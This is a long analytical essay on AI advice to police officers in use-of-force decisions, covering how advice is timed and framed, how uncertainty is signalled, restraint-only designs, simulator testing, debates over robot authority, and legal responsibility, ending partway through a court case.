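With a timer running, answering before seeing the advice reduced over-reliance by 15 points but added 14 seconds to each puzzle. Deciding whether to use force is a different task from solving a logic puzzle, and an officer might need only a few seconds to form a view. Still, officers in the Milwaukee films had only about eleven seconds after reaching for their pistols, which would leave little time for cognitive forcing, and the last second before a shot leaves none. In a standoff with a man sitting still on a wall, an officer behind cover has time to decide whether the man seems armed, hear the advice and look again.

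Limited evidence suggests that police officers anchor on what a machine shows them first. Haque, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, gave an interactive crime map to 60 people in Milwaukee. The law enforcement agents often accepted the first map, while residents and technical experts were more inclined to change the settings and generate others. But only seven participants worked in law enforcement, and using a crime map is very different from deciding whether to shoot.

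A drawback of judging before seeing the AI's advice is that people may defend their first answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which an AI contradicted a person's first answer. Higher confidence in that answer, on a five-point scale, was associated with lower odds of adopting the AI's answer (odds ratio 0.58). If the ratio applies to each point on the scale, an even chance of switching at one level corresponds to about a 37 percent chance at the next level up. The analysis covered only 27 people and had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show that committing to an answer made people less willing to switch.

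Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found the same reluctance in a much larger comparison, *Beyond AI advice*, which covered ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and the risk of rearrest. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer only 34 percent of the time. When it was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80 percent of the time. An officer who judges first may likewise reject most of the AI's wrong advice but also most of its corrections.

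The public may also prefer officers to form their own view before seeing the AI's advice. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, which used written scenarios, people's aversion to AI in diagnosis disappeared when the doctor formed an independent view before looking at the AI's output.

An officer would also need a way to record a first view. Saying "I think he's armed" over the radio could influence every officer who hears it. A supervisor could instead ask the officer to answer "armed", "unarmed" or "can't tell" on a separate channel. To stay independent, the machine would have to finish its own assessment before receiving that answer.

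### Observations and recommendations

An officer can check an observation such as "object in right hand" but can act more quickly on a recommendation such as "do not fire."

In *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, a chapter that draws on research with the Dutch police, Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) write that an explanation should ideally help a person decide whether to follow, reject or cross-check advice. A short observation can do some of this without a separate explanation. If the observation is about a suspect's hand, even an officer who can't see the hand learns what to look for.

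*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* suggests why pointing to evidence may work better than giving a verdict. In the study, trainee radiologists explained why they had changed their assessments of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had drawn attention to something they had overlooked, which may have led them to look at the image again. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement, so the AI may only have reassured them.

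Observations can still mislead, as the false report of a gun did in Taylor's dispatch experiment. "Object in right hand" is safer than "pistol", but it helps less because it is equally true of a phone. A designer could reserve "pistol" for cases where the camera has a clear view over several frames, though the warning would then sometimes come later.

A recommendation is more justified when it is based on something the officer can't see. If a drone shows a colleague walking behind the suspect, the AI could say "hold fire, officer behind him," which gives both an instruction and a reason. Even those five words take about two seconds to say, so the warning would have to come before the officer starts to pull the trigger.

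### How to show doubt

An officer told that an object is a phone also needs to know whether the system's confidence is 55 or 99 percent. For *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 criminal investigators in Britain, one of whom wanted an AI tool to indicate when it was unsure. The researchers suggest using either a numerical score or words from a "probability yardstick", which runs from "remote chance" to "almost certain".

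A numerical confidence score would be hard to use in a confrontation. "Seventy-two percent" takes time to hear, and an officer may mistake it for the chance that a man is a threat when it refers only to the object in his hand. A phrase like "probably a phone" is quicker to hear but vaguer. It could be useful if the department knows how often objects described that way turn out to be phones, in daylight and in the dark, and teaches officers those figures.

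Showing doubt doesn't guarantee that people will act on it. In one version of the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the AI displayed its confidence whenever it was unsure of its suggestion. People who used this version did not do detectably better than people who saw the same advice without the score. A useful expression of doubt should therefore include something the officer can do about it, such as "Hand unclear, view from left" instead of just "60 percent phone." This makes the message longer, and a bad suggestion could draw the officer out of cover.

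### Silence as a signal

A system may stay silent because it detects nothing worth reporting, because its confidence is low, or because a wall blocks its camera, and the officer can't tell which. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) describes a model in which a person decides first and an AI then either recommends an answer or withholds its advice. Withholding advice amounts to recommending the person's first answer, because that answer then stands. An officer already aiming at someone could therefore take silence as agreement if the system normally warns against bad shots.

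An example with invented numbers shows when that would be a mistake. Suppose officers face 100 men holding objects the officers can't identify, 50 of them pistols and 50 phones. The machine labels 40 of the phones and, wrongly, 2 of the pistols as phones, and gives no label for the rest. The unlabeled objects are 48 pistols and 10 phones, so an officer would be right to take some notice when the machine gives no label, because the chance of a pistol has risen from 50 to 83 percent.

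Now suppose that something blocks the camera in half of these encounters. The machine is then silent in 49 encounters with pistols and 30 with phones, so the chance of a pistol when it is silent is only 62 percent. When the camera is blocked, the chance is still 50 percent. An officer who has learned from clear views to expect a pistol when the machine is silent will greatly overestimate the chance of one when the camera is blocked.

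When the AI gives no advice, the officer should be able to tell whether it has detected nothing to report or has lost its view. A small light on the officer's glasses could stay on while the camera can see the suspect's hands, and go out if the camera loses sight of them or the battery dies. The light takes some of the officer's attention, and it has to be accurate, because a light that stays on after the camera loses its view would be worse than no light.

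How often an AI advises also affects how people treat its advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people a series of personal finance decisions. In one condition the AI advised every time. In the other it told users that it advised selectively, and it withheld advice on some decisions, chosen at random. The advice it gave was always sound.

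Among people who rated themselves as experts and whose first answer was wrong, acceptance of constant advice fell from 57 to 41 percent over the session, while acceptance of the selective AI's advice rose from 61 to 67 percent. These figures are rough because they come from only 182 answers. Wolczynski and colleagues think selective advice spares experts the effort of repeatedly weighing the AI's advice against their own judgment, but they estimate that this accounts for only about 2 percentage points of acceptance. People who did not see themselves as experts tended to accept selective advice less, though that difference could be due to chance.

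Police officers probably see themselves as experts on threats, so they might keep paying attention to a system that rarely gives advice. But an experiment in which the advice was always sound can't show what happens when rare advice is wrong. Swaroop and colleagues found that people working without a timer over-relied on advice more often when they received it on only some puzzles, but this difference disappeared when they were timed.

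### Advice that can only restrain

A designer could let the machine advise holding fire but never advise shooting. The officer could still ignore this advice, unlike a machine veto that locks the gun. This design is attractive because the machine could never mistakenly advise an officer to shoot a harmless person.

In a similar Canadian military study, *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) had 24 people play an infantry soldier in a simulation. In one condition, their rifle carried a device that showed a blue light when they aimed at a friend and stayed dark otherwise. With the device, they shot fewer friends and hit more of the enemies than they did without help. Advice that only signals when not to shoot can therefore reduce both mistaken shootings and missed threats when it is reliable.

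The dark light meant only "not a friend", which would describe almost everyone a police officer meets. A police version could work similarly for plain-clothes colleagues who carry a transmitter. For suspects, the machine would have to recognise a phone or an empty hand, which is much harder than detecting a signal.

Restraint-only advice can fail in two ways. If the machine mistakes a pistol for a phone and advises holding fire, an officer who obeys makes an error of commission and may be shot. If the machine fails to recognize a phone and gives no warning, an officer who takes the silence as permission may shoot the man holding it. This is an error of omission, even though the officer fires, because the officer failed to hold back without a warning. Trainers can tell officers that silence doesn't mean approval, but after months of correct warnings, officers would come to treat it as approval.

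If the system reported pistols as well as phones, officers would be less likely to treat the absence of a warning as permission to fire, but this would bring back the danger that a false report of a pistol primes an officer to fire. As with a veto, a reasonable compromise is to limit restraint advice to simple facts, such as a colleague in the line of fire, and to show the officer when the sensors don't have a clear view.

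### Who receives the advice

Advice sent straight to the officer arrives fastest, but the officer has the least attention to spare. A supervisor can compare it with the radio calls and the drone video and pass on one short message. A drone operator can also move the camera to see a hidden hand, as the operator in Chula Vista did when a reported gun turned out to be a lighter.

A second person may also be better than the officer at resolving a disagreement with the machine. Berger and colleagues tested a rule in which a person and an AI judge separately, and a second person who has seen neither answer decides when they disagree. Across the ten datasets, the rule was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI advice. The researchers paired answers that people had given alone, so no real teams worked under the rule.

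In every 100 cases, the AI was right and the first person wrong in about 21, and the reverse was true in about 13. People who received the AI's advice corrected about 7 of their own errors and adopted about 3 of the AI's. A second person breaking ties would correct about 15 of the first person's errors and adopt about 7 of the AI's. The tie-break would therefore correct roughly eight more errors but adopt four more of the AI's, making it the worse choice for anyone who considers the AI's errors more than about twice as bad as the person's.

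The approach also needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. A supervisor who has heard the officer shout "gun" is not an independent judge, so a department would need someone who watches the video without sound. If that person's answer is final, the officer no longer has the final decision. To keep the system advisory, the second person would have to do no more than tell the officer that the views differ.

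Relaying advice also delays it. In a second experiment, Bryant and Smith gave 24 people a hand-held map showing where friendly soldiers were, and in some conditions delayed its updates by 10 seconds. The delay increased mistaken shootings of friendly soldiers, even among people who knew about it. Labelling a drone picture as ten seconds old may therefore not prevent such mistakes. Removing an old message from the officer's display would be safer, although the officer would lose information that might still be true.

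### A simulator test before deployment

A department can't learn how officers will respond to advice just by asking them. Solans, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*, gave players of an oil-drilling game help from systems of differing accuracy. The players relied more on the accurate systems, but their answers in a later survey reflected accuracy less well than their behaviour did. The players also saw the result of every choice immediately, which officers often don't.

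The test should use serving officers and live advice. One model is *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, in which an AI made suggestions while doctors were still gathering information from simulated patients. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003), twelve military police went through live-fire scenarios wearing goggles that let in different amounts of light. A police test should likewise include darkness and partly hidden hands.

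Each officer would work through filmed encounters in which the suspect produces a weapon or something harmless. A computer would randomly assign each encounter no advice, correct advice or wrong advice. Every film should appear in all three conditions, so that one actor's odd gesture can't explain a difference between them. In a smaller set of films, the machine should lose its view without warning, to test whether officers treat its silence as permission.

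Officers should first see the machine give correct advice, because otherwise they would quickly learn to ignore it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists. The first 10 mammograms came with correct suggestions, and 12 of the next 40 came with wrong ones. On those 12, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced ones. Police trainers should be prepared for effects this large.

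The researchers would record false alarms, misses, the delay between the object's appearance and the officer's response, and reversals. Researchers usually measure reversals with the judge-advisor design, in which people make a judgement, receive advice, and then judge again. *More Isn't Always Better (2026)* adds confidence ratings before and after the advice. But asking for a first judgement is itself cognitive forcing. If the officer doesn't judge first, researchers would have to infer reversals from movements, such as raising a pistol and then lowering it.

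Such a test has to be large. Suppose officers without advice shoot 8.5 percent of harmless suspects, as they did in Spokane. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 12 percent, the test would need nearly 1,200 harmless encounters in each condition if every decision were independent. It would need more in practice because one officer's decisions tend to resemble each other. Several departments would probably have to share the work.

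The simulator shows how officers respond to right and wrong advice, but not how often the machine is wrong on patrol. To find that out, the department could run the machine on real footage for some months without showing officers the output. If *w* is the share of wrong advice, the expected error rate is:

*(1 − w) × error rate with correct advice + w × error rate with wrong advice*

Suppose officers shoot 8 percent of harmless suspects without advice, 4 percent with correct advice and 30 percent with wrong advice. The AI then reduces mistaken shootings only if it is wrong about fewer than about 15 percent of harmless suspects. The department should make the same calculation for failures to shoot suspects who pose a threat.

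Before the test begins, a police department should set the largest increase it would tolerate in each type of error, and it should stop deployment if the results can't rule out a bigger one. This strict rule could block a useful machine if the test is small, but the remedy is a larger test, since officers and the public would otherwise bear the risk of the uncertainty. The department should also stop deployment if officers often follow wrong advice when the object is in plain view, even if the averages look good. Any benefit would then depend on the machine being right, because officers would not be checking its advice.

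### One standoff under two designs

A caller reports a man with a gun in a bus shelter at night. Two officers stop 20 metres away and take cover behind their car. The man doesn't answer them. He has a phone half hidden by his coat, and the officers can see only that it is a dark object. A drone hovers across the street.

In the first design, the machine speaks directly to the officers, but only to advise restraint. Two minutes in, the drone gets a clear view and the machine says "hold fire". The officers hold fire, but they don't know why and still believe the man has a gun. Three minutes later he steps back under the shelter's roof, the drone loses sight of his hands, and the machine stops advising. He lifts the phone to film the officers, and one of them, hearing no objection, shoots him.

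Under the second design, a supervisor asks each officer for a judgement before passing on the machine's finding. Both say "armed". The supervisor then tells them, "Drone shows probably a phone, check his right hand." One officer looks through binoculars and changes her mind. The other can't see the hand and sticks to his first answer, but agrees to stay behind the engine and wait. When the man moves under the roof, the machine reports "no view" and the supervisor starts to relay it, but the man raises the phone before the message can help. Even so, the officers are more likely to hold fire than under the first design, because they have reason to doubt that he has a gun and a car for cover.

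If the man has both a phone and a pistol, the second design can cause the opposite error. He pockets the phone under the roof and draws the pistol. The officer who changed her mind still believes the advice "probably a phone" and hesitates. She would have been readier to fire under the first design, because "hold fire" would not have persuaded her that he was unarmed.

A department could reduce this danger by having the machine withdraw its report as soon as it loses sight of the man's hand. The machine would alert the officers directly, instead of through the supervisor, that it could no longer see what he was holding. A man who draws quickly could still fire before they had taken in the alert.

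## Arguments for and against letting the machine decide

In the designs above, the officer can fire or hold fire whatever the machine advises. But if officers often reject correct advice and follow wrong advice, a department might do better to let a good machine decide by itself. The strongest case for giving a machine final authority over force rests on four premises:

- Officers make mistakes because they are frightened or tired.
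- A machine has no life of its own to defend, so it can wait when an officer would shoot.
- A machine could become more accurate than officers at judging when force is warranted.
- Whoever makes fewer mistakes should decide.

Hamilton and Shackelford (2025) defend part of the case for letting the machine decide. In *Robocops to the Rescue?*, they argue that police robots could reduce misconduct by limiting face-to-face encounters and making policing more objective, but they warn that robots could also create new opportunities for abuse.

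### Frightened officers and patient machines

Fear plausibly causes some mistaken shootings. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, notes that officers facing real or perceived danger can panic and use lethal force when it isn't warranted. The law professor Elizabeth Joh writes in *Policing Police Robots* (2016) that robots don't lose accuracy through fatigue, boredom or stress.

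Fear can't explain every mistake, though. The officers in the Spokane simulator knew the suspects were on film, and they still shot some who were holding phones and wallets. Some of those errors probably came from the difficulty of recognising an object in a moving hand, which is a problem for a camera too. A machine set to fire at a 20 percent chance of a gun would also shoot as readily as a very nervous officer.

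The claim that a machine can take the risk of waiting is stronger. Joh points out that courts defer to officers who say they feared for their lives, even when the fear was mistaken. A robot feels no fear, so she asks whether the law should let it use force in fewer circumstances. She adds that if the law treats robots as property, they should not be allowed to defend themselves against people at all.

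But the robot can't always wait, even though it is replaceable, because other people may be in danger. A man may be aiming a pistol at a hostage, for example, or at an officer standing beside the robot.

Police can also get this benefit by having an officer operate the robot from a safe distance, while a person still decides whether to use force.

### Dallas and San Francisco

The best-known American examples of robot force are of this remote kind. In July 2016, Micah Johnson killed five police officers in Dallas, then held out in a parking garage and threatened to kill more. *Killer robots take on critics in a major showdown over policing* (Carpenter, 2023) reports that the police chief, David Brown, told officers to attach plastic explosive to a bomb disposal robot, send it close to Johnson and detonate the explosive. The explosion killed Johnson. A grand jury declined to indict the officers,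 and as of February 2023 this was the only known case of American local police killing a suspect with a robot.

San Francisco's police asked for similar powers in 2022, after a new state law required cities to set policies on military-grade equipment. They wanted permission to kill with robots when lives were at imminent risk and no better option was available. They said they had 12 working robots that could carry explosives. The city's Board of Supervisors approved the policy in the first of two votes. After a week of protest, including a letter from 51 organisations, the supervisors sent it back to committee.

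The robots in Dallas and San Francisco were meant to carry out a person's decision. Brown decided that Johnson should die, and under the San Francisco policy an operator would have decided whether to set off the explosive. In UVA Today's *Killer Robots Have Been Approved to Fight Crime* (2022), the law professor Ashley Deeks says the term "killer robots" could mislead people, because the machines can't choose whom to attack. We can therefore learn little from either case about how well a machine would decide.

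The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, wrote after the Dallas killing that officers using force remotely lack full awareness of the scene and may attack the wrong person. Its biggest concern was that police would use armed robots too often, because they make force easier and less risky for officers. Deeks describes two opposing effects, and one killing isn't enough to tell which is larger. Officers who are safe may have less reason to shoot, but departments may also become more willing to use force before it is the last resort.

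Because robots can keep officers out of danger, police can also use them to avoid force altogether. Hamilton and Shackelford describe a call in Mountain View, California, about a man brandishing a knife. Police sent drones, saw no weapon on him and resolved the incident without physical force. The officers still decided what to do, but with better information from the drones.

### When a better average is not enough

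AI is improving quickly and may eventually judge these scenes better than officers do, but "better" is hard to define. Researchers can check whether a machine is right that a man is holding a gun, but people often disagree about whether force was warranted. Developers could test the machine against the verdicts of courts or expert panels, but its accuracy would then mean agreement with those people, including any prejudices they share.

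The case for giving the machine final authority also needs evidence that it decides better alone than an officer does with its advice. Showing that it makes fewer mistakes than an unaided officer isn't enough, because a department could keep the officer and use the same machine as an adviser. The machine might do better alone, since people often handle advice badly, but no study described so far has made this comparison for police use of force.

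A lower overall error rate doesn't settle who should decide a particular case. Suppose, using invented numbers, that police have 900 ordinary encounters and 100 unusual ones, such as a man in a mental health crisis holding a toy gun.

| Encounters | Officer's errors | Machine's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 900 ordinary | 54 (6%) | 18 (2%) |
| 100 unusual | 10 (10%) | 30 (30%) |
| All 1,000 | 64 | 48 |

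The machine makes a quarter fewer errors than the officer overall but three times as many in the unusual encounters. Letting the machine decide every time is the better choice if only the totals are known, but an encounter that can be recognized as unusual is better left to the officer. If the machine decided all the ordinary encounters and the officer all the unusual ones, there would be only 28 errors.

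In practice, officers would sometimes take over when they shouldn't and fail to take over when they should. Let *x* be the share of ordinary encounters in which they wrongly take over, and *y* the share of unusual ones they wrongly leave to the machine. If those encounters are otherwise typical of their kind, then:

*errors = 28 + 36x + 20y*

If officers take over in a quarter of the ordinary encounters and miss half the unusual ones, they make 47 errors, barely fewer than the machine alone. If they do any worse, and the only goal is to reduce errors, the machine should decide every time. So the best arrangement depends on how well officers recognise the cases where the machine is likely to be wrong, which a department would have to measure.

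Totals also don't show the kinds of errors or who suffers from them. All 48 of the machine's errors could be attacks on harmless people, while most of the officer's 64 are failures to stop a threat. The machine could also make fewer errors but more of them about Black suspects. The philosopher Peter Asaro notes in a conference paper abstract, *Peter Asaro on 'Will #BlackLivesMatter to RoboCop?'*, that many people believe technologies are politically neutral. A department that shared this belief might never check who the errors affected.

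### Should whoever errs less decide?

A person's right to use force depends on more than accurate judgment. A retired marksman walking past a standoff might judge it better than the officer there, but can't take command. The state gives police their powers by law, and it can question, discipline or dismiss the officers who hold them.

A defender of machine authority can reply that these procedures don't help an innocent person who has been shot. If a machine would halve the number of wrongful killings, insisting on a human decision would lead to more deaths, and the people killed might well have preferred the machine. This reply is good if the gain is large and well established for the kind of encounter in question, but much weaker if the gain is small or was measured in tests that leave out the hardest cases.

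Fewer errors are a strong reason to give a machine more influence, but they don't settle who should decide. A city could still reasonably refuse the machine final authority for one of the reasons below.

### Judging intent and context

An officer has to judge what a person means to do, and the same object or movement can mean different things. In May 2024, sheriff's deputies in Florida answered a disturbance call and knocked on the door of Roger Fortson, a 23-year-old airman who was home alone. According to Hamilton and Shackelford, he opened the door holding a gun pointed down and was shot six times before anyone told him to drop it. The important questions were why a man might carry a gun to his own front door and whether he was about to raise it.

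Asaro (2016), in *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, uses the term "deadly design problem" for the task of designing robots that may use violence against people. He accepts that a robot might learn to recognise a gesture such as raised hands, but thinks other parts of the law on force are much harder to build in. He asks researchers to stop designing robots that use violent force against people, and to consider laws against such machines.

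Sinclair is more optimistic about the programming. He thinks designers could relatively easily include whether a suspect is armed and obeying orders, whether bystanders are present, how far away medical help is, and the current legal standards. But a program can include all these factors and still weigh them badly. Fortson was armed, but he had done nothing to suggest he would attack anyone. A machine that doesn't account for deafness may classify a deaf man as defiant when he doesn't respond to a shouted order.

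Sampson quotes a British judge, Lord Scarman, who described police discretion as "the art of suiting action to circumstance". Machines may get better at this. Officers also misread people's intentions, so the fair test is whether the machine does so less often, including in situations its designers didn't foresee. Of the main objections to machine authority, better technology is most likely to overcome the objection that machines judge circumstances poorly.

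### Killing without understanding

Another objection, which would apply even if the machine never made a mistake, is that nobody should die because of a process that cannot understand what it means to end a life. The human rights lawyer Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that machines without meaningful human control should have no role in law enforcement. He thought the case against them was even stronger in policing than in war, because police have a duty to protect the public and must make a more personal judgement before using force.

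*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Human Rights Law*, a chapter in Leiden University's repository, argues that people must decide when complex values conflict, because leaving such decisions to a machine violates human dignity. This objection is separate from concerns about accuracy, since the chapter accepts that autonomous weapons could obey the rules of war.

Critics can answer that a panicking officer may not grasp what he is doing either, and that a wrongful death is no better for the victim because a person caused it. These points have force, but they don't fully answer the objection. An officer who panics has failed to do something that he was capable of and that the public can demand of him, and a machine without understanding can't fail in this way.

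The dignity objection also applies where a person has only formal authority over the machine, because then nobody has really considered the life at stake. It is much weaker against a machine that can only veto the use of force.

One objection to letting the machine decide is that people lose their dignity when something that doesn't understand death decides whether to kill them. Making the machine more accurate wouldn't resolve this objection. A machine that truly understood death might, but people would disagree about whether it did. Those who put saving lives first may accept the loss of dignity if the machine prevents enough wrongful deaths. They differ from the objectors over values, so test results alone won't settle the dispute.

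### The same mistake everywhere

Machines running the same program can all make the same mistake, while officers in different cities make different ones. Suppose that 1,000 people in a year pull a phone from a coat in front of police. If each officer has an independent 10 percent chance of mistaking this for drawing a gun, officers will misjudge about 100 people. Now suppose that robots handle all these encounters, with a 10 percent chance that their shared program always misreads the gesture. They will misjudge either no one or all 1,000 people. The average is 100 in both cases, but if the program is wrong, the robots will misjudge about ten times as many people as the officers would.

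However, a shared fault is easier to stop. If the police switched off every robot after the fifth mistaken shot, the program would harm about five people instead of 1,000. Retraining officers in more than 18,000 American police departments would take far longer. Using the same program everywhere is therefore most dangerous when its mistakes are hard to notice, for example if it wrongly stuns people and then records that they were resisting.

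Hackers could also interfere with many machines at once. Joh notes that researchers have found ways to hack cars, insulin monitors and locks, and expects armed robots to be vulnerable too. She also worries that robots following crime predictions based on past arrests could flood neighbourhoods that police already patrol heavily, and police minor offences there more often than human officers would.

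Better technology could reduce these dangers. Police could introduce a new version in a few places first, and engineers could improve its security. But no test covers every situation, so someone would still need the power to shut the machines down quickly.

### Who would be responsible

Joh asks whether we should blame the robot, the manufacturer, the software engineer or the human operator if a robot misjudges a threat. An officer who shoots someone can explain the decision and face punishment for it, but a robot can't suffer punishment, and each person involved can blame someone else.

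Engineers could make it easier to find out what happened by recording what the robot's sensors detected, which version of the program was running and who set its thresholds. Even with these records, they may be unable to explain the decision, because, as Joh points out, people who can read a complex program's code may still not know how it reached its answer. This also weakens human supervision, because an operator who can't tell why the robot is about to fire has little basis for stopping it.

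Records don't establish who should be held responsible for a death. Lawmakers could assign responsibility in advance, for instance to the police department that uses the robot. That would give the family a party to sue, but it might not satisfy people who think an individual must make the decision to kill and be accountable for it.

### Sinclair's rules

In 2018, Sinclair tried to address several of these concerns with rules for American police. He assumed that robots would soon be able to sense, think and act nearly as well as people. His guiding idea was that the more autonomous a robot is, the less lethal it should be.

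He distinguishes three kinds of robot. A person controls a remotely operated robot completely. A semi-autonomous robot does some things by itself, such as flying at a set distance from an officer, but a person decides whether it uses force. A fully autonomous robot can make that decision itself. He also separates tactical patrol, the street-level work of an officer on foot or in a car, from operational patrol, such as a large drone watching a whole city.

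His five rules are:

1. Police robots must follow the developing law on searches. In practice this may limit how low a drone flies, what its sensors can detect inside a home and how long it can watch someone.
2. Robots on tactical patrol must have a human partner. They may work separately only on specific tasks, such as examining a crime scene, with a person supervising on the spot.
3. Operational robots must not use force at all, so that no police force can keep an armed drone circling over a city.
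4. On tactical patrol, remotely operated and semi-autonomous robots may use force, including deadly force, if a person decides. Fully autonomous robots may use less-lethal weapons, such as stun devices and pepper spray, when working with a human partner. They must not carry firearms, and nobody may program them to use deadly force.
5. If a fully autonomous robot uses force inappropriately and kills or seriously injures someone, the police agency is strictly liable. The victim can claim compensation without proving that the agency was careless.

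The rule about partners is meant partly to protect the trust officers build with residents, which Sinclair doubts a robot could earn. He expects strict liability to make agencies program and deploy robots carefully, and to discourage small departments from buying them. An agency that is sued could try to bring the manufacturer into the lawsuit. Strict liability would apply only to civil claims, not to criminal charges.

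Sinclair would ban autonomous lethal force until the technology is mature, society accepts it and its benefits outweigh its risks. He also suggests making robots favour inaction unless the situation meets every condition for force, and letting the human partner interrupt them.

The rules keep the decision to kill with a person, which largely answers the dignity objection. But they give a machine final authority over less-lethal force unless the partner steps in, and the partner may have only a second to do so while also watching the suspect. Strict liability also has gaps, because a court would still have to decide whether the force was inappropriate, and a person with a painful but minor injury would have to rely on ordinary law.

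### Less-lethal weapons also kill

A robot limited to less-lethal weapons, such as stun devices, could still take part in a killing. Joh reports that at least 48 people died in 2015 in incidents where American police used Tasers, a brand of stun device, though the weapon didn't necessarily cause every death and the figure doesn't show how often its use ends in death. Sinclair concedes that less-lethal weapons can kill, but thinks it reasonable to separate them from weapons designed to kill.

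A less dangerous weapon can also cause as many deaths if police use it more often:

*expected deaths = number of uses × chance of death per use*

Suppose a gun kills half the people police shoot and a stun device kills one person in 1,000. Then 5,000 uses of the stun device would kill five people, as many as ten shootings. The ACLU thinks overuse is an even greater danger with less-lethal weapons, because police see the stakes as lower and may use them in confusing situations such as riots.

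The objection that a machine shouldn't decide to hurt a person still applies when the weapon is a stun device, because the machine still makes the decision. Heyns (2017) suggests using the term "autonomous weapons" for machines with less-lethal weapons too, since the weapon is only something fitted to the platform.

Sinclair's distinction still has some value despite these points. A wrong shock is usually much less harmful than a wrong gunshot, and a robot that stuns a man holding a knife might keep an officer from shooting him. But an agency should count how often its robots use force as well as how often people die. Until it has good evidence about both, it would be safer to require a person to approve each shock.

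### What people accept

The reactions in Dallas and San Francisco reveal little about what the public thinks of machine authority, because people were judging force that humans controlled remotely. The reactions also differed, as Dallas residents raised little objection to how Johnson died, according to Carpenter, while San Francisco's proposal failed within about a week.

*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) describes a British workshop that looked more closely at the difference between helping officers and replacing their judgement. In small groups, 15 police participants, 11 community representatives and 4 academics rated 13 uses of AI as low, medium or unacceptable risk, with a particular focus on racial bias. None of the uses involved physical force.

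Participants were more comfortable with tools that added information than with tools that might displace human judgement. They saw AI that sorts or summarises reports as a useful aid, provided that police checked its work. But all four groups that rated tools for predicting whether an individual would reoffend called them unacceptable, objecting to the idea itself as well as to biased data.

Three of the five groups that rated AI advice on whether to continue an investigation found it unacceptable, even though an officer would still make the decision. The other two groups saw some value in it as one of several aids. People may judge a tool by how much it is likely to influence the officer, whatever the rules say about who decides.

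Jorgensen and colleagues write that participants rejected only three uses outright, but the groups were unanimous about just one of them, predicting reoffending. They were split on the investigation tool and on predicting who will become a victim of crime, which three groups rated medium risk and two unacceptable.

The organisers recruited workshop participants mainly through a police programme on racial equality, so the workshop missed people who refuse to work with the police and can't be treated as a survey of public opinion. Jorgensen and colleagues also warn against applying the ratings in other countries, since most British officers don't routinely carry guns. The distinction between informing and displacing judgement is more likely than the ratings to apply in other settings, but researchers would need to test it with examples that involve force.

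Sampson wrote in 2025 that a survey was asking thousands of people whether they feared police would blame AI when something went wrong. He gave no figures, and cautioned that a strong response might partly reflect people's general attitudes to the police.

### National and international positions

International debate has focused on war. In February 2023, Carpenter reported that dozens of countries at the United Nations wanted to ban autonomous weapons for military use, but Russia, Israel, the United States and others opposed any prohibition. Those positions may have changed since. A ban limited to military use would not cover police robots.

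Human rights law covers policing. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), a report on Creamer Media's website, predicts that police as well as armies will use autonomous weapons, and emphasizes that human rights law applies in peacetime and in war. The UN's 1990 principles on police use of force set a standard that any police robot should meet, but they were written for human officials and don't specify whether a machine may make the decision.

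In 2022, Deeks told UVA Today that it was "really hard to imagine" police in the United States using robots that decided on force independently, or doing so legally. She reasoned that the Constitution allows deadly force only in narrow circumstances. This was her expert reading of the law, and she did not point to a specific ban.

Some American reformers want an explicit rule. The Policing Project proposes a moratorium that would stop police from arming robots against people, using them in ways likely to injure anyone, or threatening people with them. It would prohibit killings like the one in Dallas as well as autonomous force, so it is much stricter than Sinclair's rules. Joh also supports a ban on robots that decide by themselves to use force, but only until there are policies on control, security and accountability. Because the federal government can't simply impose such policies on local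 police, she suggests making them a condition of federal money for robots.

European rules cover police AI more generally. Jorgensen and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act bans some police uses and classes others as high-risk, which requires human oversight and an assessment of their effects. Critics say its exceptions for law enforcement are too broad. Britain relies mostly on voluntary guidance, and as of 2025 only two police forces had published entries in the national register of algorithmic tools. Human oversight could mean that an officer makes every decision about force or merely watches a screen, so a law on police robots would need to specify which it requires.

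## Who answers when an officer follows or overrides the machine

When a machine only advises, courts and police chiefs will question the officer first. But the department chose the machine and wrote the rules for using it, and a vendor built it. The closest American precedent for dividing responsibility among them probably involves a license plate reader.

### Green v. San Francisco

On the night of March 30, 2009, Denise Green, a 47-year-old Black woman, drove her burgundy Lexus past a San Francisco police car with a plate-reading camera. The camera misread her plate, 5SOW350, as 5SOW750, the number of a stolen vehicle. In *Denise Green v. City & County of San Francisco*, Sessions (2014) describes what followed, writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

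The officer in the camera car, Alberto Esparza, couldn't read the blurry photograph or see the plate itself. He already had a suspect in custody, so he radioed the number for other officers to act on. A dispatcher confirmed that 5SOW750 was wanted, but said it belonged to a grey GMC truck. Sergeant Ja Han Kim heard all this, saw that the first three characters on the Lexus matched, and followed it. He stopped behind it at a red light with a clear view of the plate, but never read the whole number.

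Kim pulled Green over once other officers had arrived. At least four officers drew their guns, and Kim handcuffed her on her knees, although she obeyed every order. He searched her and the car before he checked her full plate number and discovered the mistake. She says the stop lasted 18 to 20 minutes, while the police say it was much shorter.

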